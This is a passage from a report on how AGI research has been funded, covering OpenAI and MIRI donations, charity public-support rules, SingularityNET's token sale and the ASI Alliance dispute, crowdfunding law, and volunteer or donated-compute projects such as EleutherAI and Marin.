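It is less clear whether donations could have been enough. In Fortune's *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (2019), OpenAI's leaders argued for bringing in investors who would profit if it succeeded. A few individuals and foundations could in principle have given billions, and one of OpenAI's founders was among the richest men in the world. But OpenAI's donors were willing to give far less than they had. No donor offered anything close to billions, and a laboratory planning to double its spending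 every year could hardly wait for one to appear.

The gifts then almost stopped. In 2021, the year after GPT-3's release, the nonprofit took in $3,066.

### SIAI and MIRI

The Singularity Institute began on a much smaller scale, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins, and started accepting donations in April 2001. Its 2009 budget was still only about $540,000, judging by the size of that year's theft.

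Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became an important backer through a matching challenge. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that he matched other people's gifts, up to a total of $100,000, from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006. If donors gave enough to use the full match, the institute would receive $200,000.

Matching gives small donors a reason to give now, and it shows the large donor that other people care about the project. But it doubles small donors' gifts only if the large donor would not have given the matching money anyway. Thiel went on supporting the institute for years, so he may well have given much of the $100,000 without the challenge. In that case the challenge still helped attract small donors, but each dollar they gave added less than two dollars to the institute's funds.

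Open Philanthropy later became a major donor to MIRI. It gave $500,000 in 2016, $3.75 million in 2017 and $7.7 million over two years in 2020. Holden Karnofsky, who had advised donors against giving to MIRI in 2012, was running Open Philanthropy when it began these grants. If spread evenly over the two years, the 2020 grant would have covered more than half of MIRI's spending in 2021.

Cryptocurrency was the other large source. Rising prices made some of MIRI's supporters rich, and US tax law encourages them to give coins directly, because a donor can usually deduct the full market value without paying tax on the gain. Gifts surged in 2017 and included one from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. In May 2021 MIRI announced about $15.6 million in cryptocurrency from an anonymous donor and about $4.4 million from Buterin. Unusually, the anonymous donor barred MIRI from spending more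 than $2.5 million of the gift a year until 2024.

Those two gifts made up nearly four fifths of MIRI's 2021 revenue, which Intellispect's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a compilation of tax-return data, puts at $25.6 million. Revenue fell to $1.9 million in 2022, and Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Form 990* (2025) gives about $1.9 million for 2023 and $1.5 million for 2024. An organisation whose income varies this much can't base its hiring on one good year, and MIRI has drawn on its savings. According to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, it spent $6.5 million in 2024, about $5 million more than it took in, and ended the year with net assets of about $15.2 million. At that rate the money would last roughly three more years.

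### The public support test

Relying on a few large donors can also cost a nonprofit its status as a public charity. The one-third test covers five years of support, and the calculation has four steps:

1. Add up all support for the five years, including gifts, interest and dividends, but leaving out gains from selling capital assets.
2. Take 2% of that total. This is the most that any one donor's gifts can contribute to public support.
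3. Add up the gifts, counting each donor only up to the 2% cap. Gifts from government bodies and publicly supported charities count in full.
4. Divide the result by total support.

Suppose a small AGI charity receives $10 million over five years. Its founder gives $6 million, a second rich donor gives $3 million, and 500 other people give $1 million between them, each within the $200,000 cap. The last column shows the result if the founder instead gives the same money through a donor-advised fund at a publicly supported charity.

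| Donor | Amount given | Counts as public | Counts if the founder uses a donor-advised fund |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Founder | $6 million | $0.2 million | $6 million |
| Second donor | $3 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| 500 others | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Public support | | $1.4 million (14%) | $7.2 million (72%) |

The charity fails by a wide margin in the first case and passes easily in the second, although it depends on the founder equally in both. Without such a fund, a charity whose donors all give more than the cap needs at least 17 donors to pass, because 16 donors at 2% each make only 32%.

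A charity that fails the one-third test can still qualify if it gets at least 10% of its support from the public and other facts, such as its fundraising, show that it is trying to attract broad support. A charity can also leave an "unusual grant" out of the calculation, which helps when someone unexpectedly makes a very large gift. Passing the test in one year protects a charity's status for the next.

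OpenAI passed the public support test comfortably. Its total support from 2016 to 2020 was $133.3 million, so the cap was about $2.67 million per donor. It subtracted $41.0 million for gifts above the cap and reported public support of $92.1 million, or 69.1%, a high share for a laboratory funded mostly by very rich people and their foundations.

Intermediaries probably account for much of it. If all of Musk's $38 million came through other charities and so counted in full, capping it as a personal gift would have cut the public share to about 43%, and OpenAI would still have passed. Other large gifts may have counted in full for the same reason. If OpenAI had received all of Open Philanthropy's $30 million and Newell's $20 million and applied the ordinary cap to each, the excess would have totalled about $44.7 million. OpenAI subtracted less than that for all its donors combined, so at least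 some of this money must have counted differently.

In its *Form 990* for 2024, the OpenAI charity reported only $7.7 million of gifts over five years, none of it above the per-donor cap of about $177,000, and a public share of 86.75%. The $5.0 million that arrived in 2023 must therefore have come from publicly supported charities, government bodies or a large number of smaller donors. A donor-advised fund would be the simplest explanation.

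These small gifts help determine the tax status of the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity. It is therefore exempt from the rule that private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets each year, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out. The rule has exceptions, but 5% of the Foundation's $167 billion would be more than $8 billion a year, roughly 200 times what it gave away in 2025.

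The test could become harder to pass if OpenAI's company ever pays large dividends. Dividends count towards total support but not towards public support, and even $100 million in dividends would far exceed $7.7 million in gifts. Selling shares at a profit wouldn't have that effect, because capital gains don't enter the calculation.

### Newer donor-backed projects

Donors have continued to fund AI research since OpenAI turned to investors, but few of the newer projects aim to build AGI by training ever larger models.

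The Astera Institute aims at AGI most directly, and its researchers draw on ideas from neuroscience. McCaleb, who donated to OpenAI in 2018, founded Astera and endowed it with money he made in cryptocurrency. Because he is its main funder, Astera doesn't have to keep persuading outside donors, but its plans depend on his continued interest.

The Thousand Brains Project is also trying to build general intelligence based on the brain. It grew out of Numenta, a company co-founded by Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot handheld computer. Its software is meant to learn as an animal does, by moving around and sensing objects, instead of by training on huge collections of text. The project publishes its code for anyone to use. In 2024 the Gates Foundation committed at least $2.69 million to the project over two years.

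The ARC Prize Foundation pays other people to make progress towards AGI. Its tests, designed by the researcher François Chollet, measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar puzzles. In its 2025 contest it offered a grand prize of $700,000 to a team that scored 85% with limited computing, and required winners to publish their solutions. A prize donor pays only for results, which avoids much of the uncertainty that troubled Karnofsky in 2012. The contestants bear that risk instead and need other income while they work.

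LawZero raised roughly $30 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy. Its planned system falls just outside this report's definition of AGI.

Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, is much larger and focuses more on open models and scientific research than on AGI itself. In August 2025 it announced $152 million to build open models for science over five years. The US National Science Foundation was to provide $75 million and Nvidia $77 million, so the project does not rely on private philanthropists.

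Even the largest of these sums is small compared with a leading company's costs. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. All the gifts it received between 2016 and 2020 would cover less than four days of that spending. LawZero's $30 million would cover about 19 hours, and a sum equal to MIRI's total spending in 2024 would cover a little over four hours.

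These comparisons are most damaging for projects that want to train the same kind of model as the companies. Astera and the Thousand Brains Project are trying a different design, and the Thousand Brains researchers expect theirs to need far less data and computing. A few million dollars a year may be enough for them to find out whether the idea works on simple tasks. They can't yet know whether it would be enough to build a complete AGI, and OpenAI's founders also started with a much lower estimate of the money they needed than the one they reached in 2017.

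## Tokens and shares sold to enthusiasts

SingularityNET raised $36 million from token buyers in December 2017, slightly more than the OpenAI charity received in gifts that year. Ben Goertzel had spent decades asking rich individuals for money. The token sale gave him several thousand backers who had all paid in full at the start, so none could threaten to withhold a later instalment.

### SingularityNET's sale

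A token project usually begins with a foundation that receives the money and pays the team. DEXTools' *What Is SingularityNET (AGIX, ASI Alliance)?* describes the SingularityNET Foundation as a Dutch nonprofit, but FinSMEs (2017) called the project Swiss-based when it published the press release about the sale.

The founders then decide how many tokens to create and who gets them. SingularityNET created one billion, which it called AGI and renamed AGIX in 2021. *SingularityNET (AGI) ICO Analysis*, a blog post from the time of the sale, gives the planned split. Buyers took all 500 million tokens on offer, according to Invest in Blockchain's *Gone in 60 Seconds*, so they paid about 7.2 cents per token. The table's last column values every group's tokens at that price.

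| Recipient | Share | Tokens | Value at 7.2 cents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buyers in the sale | 50% | 500 million | $36.0 million |
| Reward pool | 20% | 200 million | $14.4 million |
| Founders | 18% | 180 million | $13.0 million |
| Foundation | 8% | 80 million | $5.8 million |
| Campaign supporters | 4% | 40 million | $2.9 million |

The founders couldn't sell their tokens immediately because the tokens became available in stages. Selling half to the public was not unusual. Bancor, which also sold tokens in 2017, set aside 50% for contributors (Fortune, 2017).

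People who wanted to buy SingularityNET's tokens had to register and prove their identity. More than 20,000 registered and asked for $361 million of tokens, ten times the $36 million limit. SingularityNET's anti-money-laundering checks cut the number of people to about 5,000. Bitcoin Suisse, a Swiss cryptocurrency firm, helped run the sale, according to finews.asia's *Swiss Firm Breaks Crypto Record*.

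The sale took two days, although it is famous for taking about a minute. In an email to supporters, which one of them reposted as *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs*, the team explained that each person could spend at most 5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, on 21 December. That was roughly $4,000. The team lifted the cap the next day, and buyers took the remaining tokens in 66 seconds.

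The team's email gave the number of participants as "4000+" and the press release gave it as 5,000, so the average buyer spent between $7,200 and $9,000. That is well above the first day's cap, so some people must have bought much more on the second day. The press release praised the sale for "guaranteeing everybody the opportunity to participate", but about three quarters of those who registered did not take part. The supporter who reposted the email also complained that US rules for accredited investors, broadly people with high incomes or large savings, would keep many Americans out of sales like this one.

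Buyers can resell a token to anyone once it is listed on an exchange, and many buy for that reason. *Digital Tulips?* (Benedetti and Kostovetsky, 2021) examines about 4,000 planned and completed coin offerings. The tokens that reached an exchange opened on average 179% above their sale price, only about 16 days after the sale. Since buyers could hope for profits like that, the $361 million of demand for SingularityNET's tokens is weak evidence that people wanted to pay for AGI.

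### What the buyers got

Buyers could spend the tokens in SingularityNET's marketplace or resell them, but got no share in the project or in any AGI it might build. *AGIX digital asset info* (2023), a fact sheet from the Korean exchange Coinone, therefore classes AGIX as a utility token, meaning one that people buy to use a service.

Even a successful marketplace might not have made the tokens valuable. A customer can buy tokens just before paying for a service, and the seller can exchange them for dollars right away. Because nobody needs to hold the tokens for long, a small stock of them could support a lot of business.

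Buyers could expect a vote, but according to the *ICO Analysis* post, taking part in the network's governance would require two kinds of reputation. Participants could improve one by committing more tokens, while the other depended on ratings.

### How the treasury pays for research

The ether SingularityNET collected was worth $36 million at the time of the sale, but ether's price fell by more than 80% during 2018. A foundation that kept it all would have ended that year with less than $7 million, while one that sold it promptly would have avoided the loss.

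A foundation can also pay its bills with its own tokens, and create more if the rules allow. SingularityNET later doubled its token limit to two billion. Coinone's fact sheet lists each month's new issue as 98.5% of the previous month's. If the first month's issue is *a*, the total over all time is *a* / (1 − 0.985), so *a* must be 15 million for the new tokens to total one billion. After 24 months the formula gives about 304 million new tokens, which fits the 1.303 billion in existence by mid-2023. The issue shrinks every month, but Tokenomist, a data service, lists releases as late as 2112.

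Half of the tokens in Coinone's breakdown go to a foundation wallet and 30% to Deep Funding, SingularityNET's grant programme. The breakdown presumably covers the second billion tokens, because the public had already bought half of the first. If so, the foundation will eventually receive 500 million new tokens, as many as the public bought in 2017. A buyer who owned 1% of the tokens that year and keeps the same number will end up with 0.5%. This works rather like a tax on holders, because the project can raise money by selling new tokens and the extra supply tends to lower the price of existing ones.

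Through Deep Funding, SingularityNET issues calls for proposals that name the problems it wants solved and the money set aside for them. Researchers apply, and evaluators choose among the applications. In one call, SingularityNET offered $1.25 million in 14 areas and paid out over $1 million to 16 projects, according to *SingularityNET awards $1 million in global AI grants* (Knowles, 2025). Elija Perrier, in Brisbane, received $80,000 to study what quantum computing could contribute to AGI. Seb Wiechers, in the Netherlands, received $27,000 to assemble training text for language models in MeTTa, SingularityNET's own programming language.

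The evaluators judged each proposal's technical strength and its fit with SingularityNET's technology. Judging fit is sensible if the aim is to finish OpenCog Hyperon, which all 16 projects use. But it also means token holders won't learn from the grants whether some other design would be a better use of their money. The average grant was a little over $60,000, which might pay one researcher for a year.

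### How token holders vote

The best-documented votes took place in April 2024, when SingularityNET was planning to merge its token with those of two other blockchain projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol. Fetch.ai makes software agents that act for their users, and Ocean Protocol runs a data marketplace.

On Fetch.ai's network, only holders who have staked their tokens can vote. Staking means locking up tokens to help secure the network, and most holders do it by assigning them to a validator, an operator who runs some of the network's computers. A validator's vote also covers the tokens assigned to it, unless their holders vote themselves.

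The proposal to merge AGIX received 99.55% of the votes on a turnout of 43.79%, above the required 40% (Valopers, *ASI-02*, 2024). The proposal to merge Ocean's token received 99.75% on a turnout of 43.74% (Valopers, *ASI-03*, 2024).

Turnout here is a share of staked tokens, so it doesn't measure how many people voted. About 242 million of Fetch.ai's tokens, called FET, counted in the AGIX vote, out of roughly 552 million staked and 1.15 billion in existence. That is about a fifth of the supply. The proposal had almost no opponents but only narrowly met the turnout requirement. It would have failed if the holders or validators behind 21 million FET, less than 2% of the supply, had stayed away.

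A few validators can hold a great deal of voting power under this system. *Beyond the Token Merger* (Hayes, 2026), an article that appears to be AI-written, reports that about 25,000 holders had staked 557 million FET with 91 validators. The average validator would then vote with about 6 million FET unless the owners voted themselves.

SingularityNET's original token allocation also favoured insiders. Once the founders' share was fully released, the founders and the foundation together had 260 million tokens. If holders of only half the publicly sold tokens voted, the insiders could win by 260 million to 250 million even with every outside voter against them.

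AGIX holders approved the merger in their own vote. CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reported a significant majority but gave no turnout figure. Ocean's token holders apparently had no such vote, since the official notice, *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024), attributes the approval only to the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities.

### The merger of 2024

The three projects had announced the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, or ASI Alliance, in March 2024. They remained separate organisations but used FET as their common token. Conversion was voluntary, at 0.433350 FET per AGIX and 0.433226 FET per OCEAN, Ocean's token.

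The alliance rescheduled the start of its token merger from 13 June to 15 July, according to *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Announces Revised Timeline for Token Merger* (2024), but conversions began on 1 July. CUDOS, a network that rents out computing power, joined later that year, and holders of its token paid a 5% merger fee. The alliance planned to rename the merged token ASI, but exchanges still listed it as FET in mid-2026, according to Datawallet's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI)*.

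After the merger, each foundation kept its own reserves but could now convert them to FET and sell them on the shared market. A large sale by one member would hurt holders who had come from the others, and those holders had no say over that member's treasury.

### Ocean Protocol leaves

The ASI Alliance's open letter *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, which gives one side of the dispute, cites a technical note in which Ocean said it had placed 719.1 million OCEAN, 51% of the supply, in a wallet "for community incentives". Several people held keys to the wallet and had to approve payments jointly. The alliance's founding paper of April 2024 said that about 700 million OCEAN would still fund such incentives after the merger.

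In June 2025 Ocean's DAO moved its assets to Ocean Expeditions, a new Cayman Islands entity whose only director was Bruce Pon, one of Ocean's founders. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is supposed to govern itself through software and its members' votes. On 1 July Ocean Expeditions converted 661 million OCEAN into about 286 million FET.

On 9 October 2025 the Ocean Protocol Foundation left the alliance with immediate effect. It said it wanted control of its own funding and token, and promised to spend part of the profits from its spin-off companies on buying and destroying OCEAN. By then holders had converted about 81% of all OCEAN, according to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*. Nearly three fifths of that had come from the community reserve. Another 270 million OCEAN remained unconverted at 37,334 addresses.

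Humayun Sheikh, the head of Fetch.ai, accused Ocean of selling tokens that belonged to the community and offered $250,000 to anyone who could identify the people holding the DAO's keys. Unchained reported that the blockchain investigators Bubblemaps had traced nearly 270 million FET, worth about $120 million, to the exchange Binance or a private dealer by 14 October. Ocean said it had raised $22.4 million.

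These numbers are hard to reconcile. Selling 270 million FET for $22.4 million would mean a price of about 8 cents each, but Bubblemaps valued the tokens at more than 40 cents. Ocean Expeditions may have sold only some of the tokens it moved, since a transfer to an exchange isn't necessarily a sale, or it may have sold at a steep discount. The public ledger shows where the tokens went but not what buyers paid off the chain.

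Ocean called the accusations "false, misleading, and libelous", as Yellow reported, and pointed out that neither the DAO nor Ocean Expeditions had signed the merger agreement. According to BeInCrypto, it also said Fetch.ai still owed 110.9 million FET to the bridge, the software through which holders convert OCEAN into FET. Converting the remaining 270 million OCEAN at the agreed rate would take about 117 million FET, so the 110.9 million would cover nearly all of it.

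According to Datawallet, Ocean in turn accused SingularityNET and Fetch.ai of large token sales that drained the market of buyers, of pressing Ocean to convert the DAO's treasury, and of trying to close the bridge in August 2025. SingularityNET and Fetch.ai have disputed Ocean's account of the alliance, and the alliance maintained that losing Ocean did not affect its core technology.

The charge about token sales is at least plausible. If SingularityNET's foundation receives 500 million new AGIX over the years, it can convert them into about 217 million FET, not far short of Ocean's 286 million. But SingularityNET's new tokens arrive on a published schedule, whereas Ocean had described its reserve as money for community rewards.

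### The lawsuit in New York

A settlement seemed close on 24 October 2025, when a news post collected by Bubblemaps (2025) reported that Ocean would return FET worth about $120 million. The parties evidently did not settle, because on 4 November Fetch.ai and three token holders sued Ocean, its DAO and its founders in a federal court in New York.

The plaintiffs are seeking class-action status on behalf of other token holders. They allege fraud and breach of contract, among other things, and say that Ocean sold about 263 million FET, more than a tenth of the tokens then in circulation. They are asking for damages and for Ocean to give up its gains. Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, told CryptoSlate that the suit seemed "designed for consumption on social media" (*Crypto's flagship AI project fractures*). Goertzel said Ocean's actions had unpleasantly surprised him but that he would leave the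 legal questions to lawyers.

In February 2026 the defendants asked for dismissal, arguing that a New York court has no jurisdiction over founders based in Romania and Germany or over a decentralised organisation (Law360, *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*, 2025). The dispute was unresolved in mid-2026.

Ocean's point about the merger agreement is a reasonable answer to its former partners if the DAO really was independent, but a weaker one to token holders, who are relying on what Ocean told the public. In its letter, the alliance asks who chose the keyholders and whether any community vote approved the conversion. Ocean had given up the power to create more OCEAN, but the keyholders could still spend the tokens that already existed.

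Such gaps between promises and software were common well before the merger. *Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared the promises of the 50 largest coin offerings of 2017 with their code. Many issuers had never promised to protect buyers against self-dealing by insiders, and even more had left such protection out of their code. A significant number had kept the power to change the rules through undisclosed code.

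### What $1,000 became

FET peaked at $3.45 in March 2024, the month the merger was announced. By June 2026 it was trading at 19 to 20 cents, about 94% lower, so $1,000 of FET bought at the peak was worth about $57.

The buyers of December 2017 did better. At 7.2 cents per token, $1,000 bought about 13,900 AGI, which later converted into about 6,020 FET. Those were worth nearly $21,000 at the peak and about $1,170 in June 2026, a gain of 17% over eight and a half years, before inflation. Ether cost around $750 at the time of the sale, so $1,000 kept in ether would have been worth roughly $3,000 by September 2026.

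The plaintiffs in the Ocean dispute blame Ocean for the fall in FET's price. Ocean blames its partners' sales and the poor results of a listed fitness company that had planned to buy FET on a large scale. By Bubblemaps' valuation, FET was at about 67 cents when Ocean Expeditions converted its tokens in July 2025, already 81% below its peak, so Ocean's sales may have deepened the later fall but can't explain the earlier and much larger one.

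A falling price also cuts what a project can spend on research. Datawallet puts recent releases of newly issued AGIX at about 2.59 million FET each, close to the monthly formula's figure for mid-2026. Each was worth about $500,000. If the foundation still gets half, its income from new tokens was about $250,000 a month, compared with almost $7 million at the peak price. That income is even less steady than MIRI's income from donations.

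### The theft of September 2026

On the weekend of 19 September 2026, a thief attacked Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and NuNet, a computing project that grew out of SingularityNET. NuNet had raised $2 million in under 90 seconds in its own token sale, according to City AM's *SingularityDAO Launchpad's debut project NuNet closes $2m sale in 90 seconds*.

The attack went through the bridges that move tokens between blockchains. A bridge normally locks or destroys a token on one chain and releases a matching one on the other, once someone with the right digital key signs for the transfer. The thief broke into SingularityNET's cloud systems and obtained valid signatures, according to Rekt (2026), a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts. The bridge then accepted the false transfers.

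*$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) describes how the thief took 8.7 million existing FET and created other tokens, including 900 million AGIX and 400 million of NuNet's. By then, SingularityNET was producing about 6 million AGIX a month under its official schedule. The counterfeit tokens brought in little because they made prices collapse. For example, a batch of 500 million tokens from a smaller project sold for $30.

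The genuine FET sold for about $1.2 million, more than half of the roughly $2.25 million the thief made. Another $289,575 came from a contract that held money for staff pay. The price of FET fell only about 5%. White notes in *Single attacker steals $2.25 million from three crypto projects* that the attacker emptied 16 wallets across the three companies, a sign of deep access to their systems. Most of the keys had still not changed when Toon's article appeared.

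Holders had voted on whether to merge their tokens, but the attack showed that whoever had the keys could add 900 million AGIX without asking them. For holders, this lack of control mattered more than the money stolen.

### Selling shares to small investors

A company can raise money from small backers by selling them shares. US law long made this difficult, because a firm selling shares to the general public had to complete an expensive registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Token sales seemed to avoid this requirement until July 2017, when the SEC concluded that tokens from The DAO, a crowdfunded investment project, were legally securities, like shares. This helps explain why later token sales often excluded Americans.

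Congress created a cheaper route in 2012, and the SEC's rules for it, known as Regulation Crowdfunding, took effect in 2016. An offering works as follows:

1. The company files a Form C, a public document that names its directors and main owners, describes its finances and explains how it will use the money. Larger offerings need accounts that an outside accountant has reviewed or audited.
2. It sells through one registered broker or website and sets a target and a deadline. If it misses the target, the investors get their money back.
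3. It can raise at most $5 million in 12 months. The original limit was about $1 million.
4. Investors generally can't resell for a year, and the company has to publish yearly reports for at least some time afterwards.

The rules also limit ordinary people's losses by capping how much they can invest across all such offerings in a year. Anyone whose income or net worth is below $124,000 may invest up to 5% of whichever is higher, or $2,500 if that is more. A person who earns $60,000 and has $40,000 in savings could therefore invest $3,000, less than half of what the average buyer spent in SingularityNET's sale alone.

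Many start-ups making these offerings sell investors a contract that turns into shares only if the company later raises money from larger investors or is sold. If neither happens, the investor may wait indefinitely for shares.

The $5 million limit is a serious drawback for an AGI company, since it is less than a seventh of what SingularityNET raised. Another route, Regulation A, allows up to $75 million a year but requires the SEC's approval and more paperwork. In return, small shareholders get some of what SingularityNET's token buyers lacked, including standardised accounts and a claim on profits.

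### How often crowdfunded projects fail

Using Twitter activity as their measure, Benedetti and Kostovetsky found that only about 44% of projects from the coin-offering boom were still active four months after their sale ended. Among projects whose tokens were listed on an exchange, the figure was about 84%. SingularityNET was still operating almost nine years after its sale, much longer than the typical project lasted.

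Failure is less common among companies that sell shares through crowdfunding, at least in the early years. Signori and Vismara (2018), in *Does Success Bring Success?*, followed 212 firms that raised money on Crowdcube, a British website, between 2011 and 2015. By 2017, about 18% had failed and 35% had raised more money or been bought. The sample leaves out firms that missed their funding target, so the figures make crowdfunding look somewhat better than it is.

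Kickstarter, where people pay in advance for a product, has the best record of delivery. *The Dynamics of Crowdfunding* (Mollick, 2014) looked at 381 funded design and technology projects and found that more than three quarters delivered late, though few failed outright. In a larger survey the following year, answered by over 47,000 backers, Mollick found that about 9% of projects never delivered what they had promised.

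Most of those projects were making things that people already knew how to make, such as a watch or a board game, and their backers could hold them to a delivery date. SingularityNET's buyers had no such date for AGI, and its press release called a coordinated AGI within the network "a long term goal".

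## Volunteer labour and donated computing

EleutherAI built its best-known models almost entirely with unpaid work and borrowed computers. Such gifts are harder to value than cash. A cloud company may lend machines that would otherwise stand idle, so the gift can cost it much less than the market price. US tax law also favours cash gifts, because donors can't deduct the value of unpaid time or of letting a charity use property for free.

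### EleutherAI's models

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI in July 2020 on the chat platform Discord. Leahy told VentureBeat that it started as "something of a joke", when he suggested that someone try to replicate GPT-3, OpenAI's new language model. OpenAI had kept the model private, so outsiders couldn't study how it worked. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) recall that the early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could join the server, and there was no formal membership.

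The volunteers assembled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text for training language models, then trained a series of models on borrowed chips.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Lender of the computing |
|---|---|---:|---|
| GPT-Neo | 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Google |
| GPT-J | 2021 | 6 billion | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | CoreWeave |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. GPT-3 has 175 billion, about nine times as many as the largest of these models. Each of these models was still the largest public model of its type when it came out.

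Google lent its AI chips, called TPUs, through the TPU Research Cloud. Researchers can apply to this programme for free use of clusters of more than 1,000 TPUs, according to Analytics India Magazine. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent the graphics processors (GPUs) for the 20-billion-parameter model.

### Why the volunteers became employees

Phang and colleagues report that some of EleutherAI's unpaid members lost interest in a project, delivered their work late or never delivered it. Because EleutherAI discussed nearly everything in public, better-funded laboratories could take its ideas and publish first. In its retrospective, the group concluded that most contributors could not sustain advanced research on top of a 40-hour working week.

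By the time EleutherAI became a nonprofit in early 2023, more than twenty of its regular contributors were working on research full-time. According to The Decoder, its backers included Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave, Lambda, the design company Canva and Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub. Stella Biderman, who became its executive director, said in LBCI's *Stability AI, Hugging Face and Canva back new AI research nonprofit* that a full-time staff could take on longer and more complicated projects than volunteers.

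But companies could easily outbid a nonprofit for staff. Biderman said employees who left for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tripled or quadrupled their pay, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). EleutherAI's yearly budget was under $3 million. Biderman declined a venture capitalist's offer to raise $100 million for it if it gave up its charitable status.

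In late 2026 EleutherAI listed 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The Chronicle of Philanthropy had reported hundreds of volunteer researchers the year before, though that figure may include people who helped only occasionally.

### Access or AGI?

EleutherAI's declared goal was open models, not AGI. Biderman wrote in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, a statement to a US Senate forum, that its founders expected models like GPT-3 to be the future of AI and thought that withholding them hindered research on their flaws.

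EleutherAI's later choices support her account. Once other groups were releasing large models, it stopped trying to build the biggest one and turned to studying how models work. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of models with saved copies from different stages of training, so researchers could see how a model changes as it learns. Its current work includes openly licensed training text, research on how models learn, and safeguards that still work after someone retrains an open model. An organisation trying to reach AGI first would have had good reason to take the $100 million.

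Some members did care about AGI, mostly as a danger. EleutherAI ran discussions and reading groups on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leahy and Black left to found an alignment company, Conjecture. That worry conflicts somewhat with EleutherAI's openness, and Phang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't vet every public discussion as carefully as a major release.

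### Thirteen thousand volunteers

LAION, a German nonprofit, asked volunteers to write good example conversations and rate a model's answers. A newly trained language model only continues whatever text it receives, so developers train it further on such conversations and ratings to make it a useful assistant. Companies usually pay for this material and often keep it to themselves.

LAION's Open Assistant project collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). That averages about 12 messages and 34 ratings per person. If each message took five minutes to write, the average volunteer would have spent an hour writing, and all the messages together would have taken one person more than seven years of full-time work. Models trained on the conversations did consistently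 better on standard tests than the models they started from.

LAION declared the project complete later in 2023, and the conversations remain free to use. Volunteers suited this job because it split into thousands of small, separate tasks. Someone who left after an hour had still contributed 12 messages, whereas a half-written training program may be useless to the team.

### What the lenders gain

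CoreWeave received publicity and a short head start in return for its GPUs. EleutherAI (2022) delayed the public download of GPT-NeoX-20B for seven days to thank its computing donors. During that week, people could try the model on goose.ai, a service that CoreWeave ran with another company, Anlatan. CoreWeave also promoted the model on its website as the largest publicly accessible language model. The delay was a small concession for computing that EleutherAI couldn't have bought, and afterwards anyone could download the model for free.

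Chip makers have a longer-term interest in donating computing, because researchers who write software for one kind of chip may find it hard to switch to another. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin, an open language-model project, at Stanford in 2024 to do AI research in public, without AGI as a stated goal. Google lent them 512 TPU cores, on which they trained a model with 8 billion parameters that equalled or beat a Meta model of the same size on 16 of 19 tests. In 2026, Marin had to switch to a different kind of chip.

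Their next model, with 32 billion parameters, was much harder to train. Google could take back the chips it ran on at short notice, the training became unstable, and Marin had only one full-time employee to deal with both problems. The team finished the model after moving it to a more dependable group of chips. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that the project had by then more or less exhausted what one person could do with borrowed infrastructure and "whatever compute happened to be lying around".

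Marin then joined Open Athena, a nonprofit that brings advanced AI to universities, and grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year. In 2026 the foundation of Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori paid for the computing to train a 535-billion-parameter model. Huang said that researchers need models near the frontier that they can "build, study, and understand", according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). His foundation gets no share in the model, but Nvidia stands to gain if open research moves to its chips. Before the run, Marin had to adapt all its software, written for Google's TPUs, to run on Nvidia GPUs at CoreWeave.

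*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that the main training finished on 5 November 2026. It used 18 trillion tokens (fragments of text). A smaller Marin model gives some idea of what the project can achieve. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) puts that model nine to fifteen months behind the best open models of similar size, a respectable result for a team of ten.

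### How training over the internet works

A project without a generous lender of computing power can try to pool computers in many places. Volunteers have done this for decades in other sciences. Folding@home, for example, uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move, and each machine can work on its own piece of the problem.

Training a language model is hard to divide among volunteers' computers because the chips have to share results so frequently. In a data centre, each chip processes some text, works out how the model should change, and sends the result to all the others, often several times a second (Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* gives a plain account). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model of 671 billion parameters this way over home internet connections would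 take about 5,000 years.

The usual solution is to share updates much less often and to make them much smaller. Covenant-72B, a model that an international group of participants trained in 2025 and 2026, worked like this:

1. Each participant starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the text.
2. It trains alone for 30 steps, which takes about 20 minutes.
3. It works out how far its model has moved from the starting copy, compresses that difference and uploads it.
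4. All the participants download the accepted updates, average them and apply the result, so they have identical models again.

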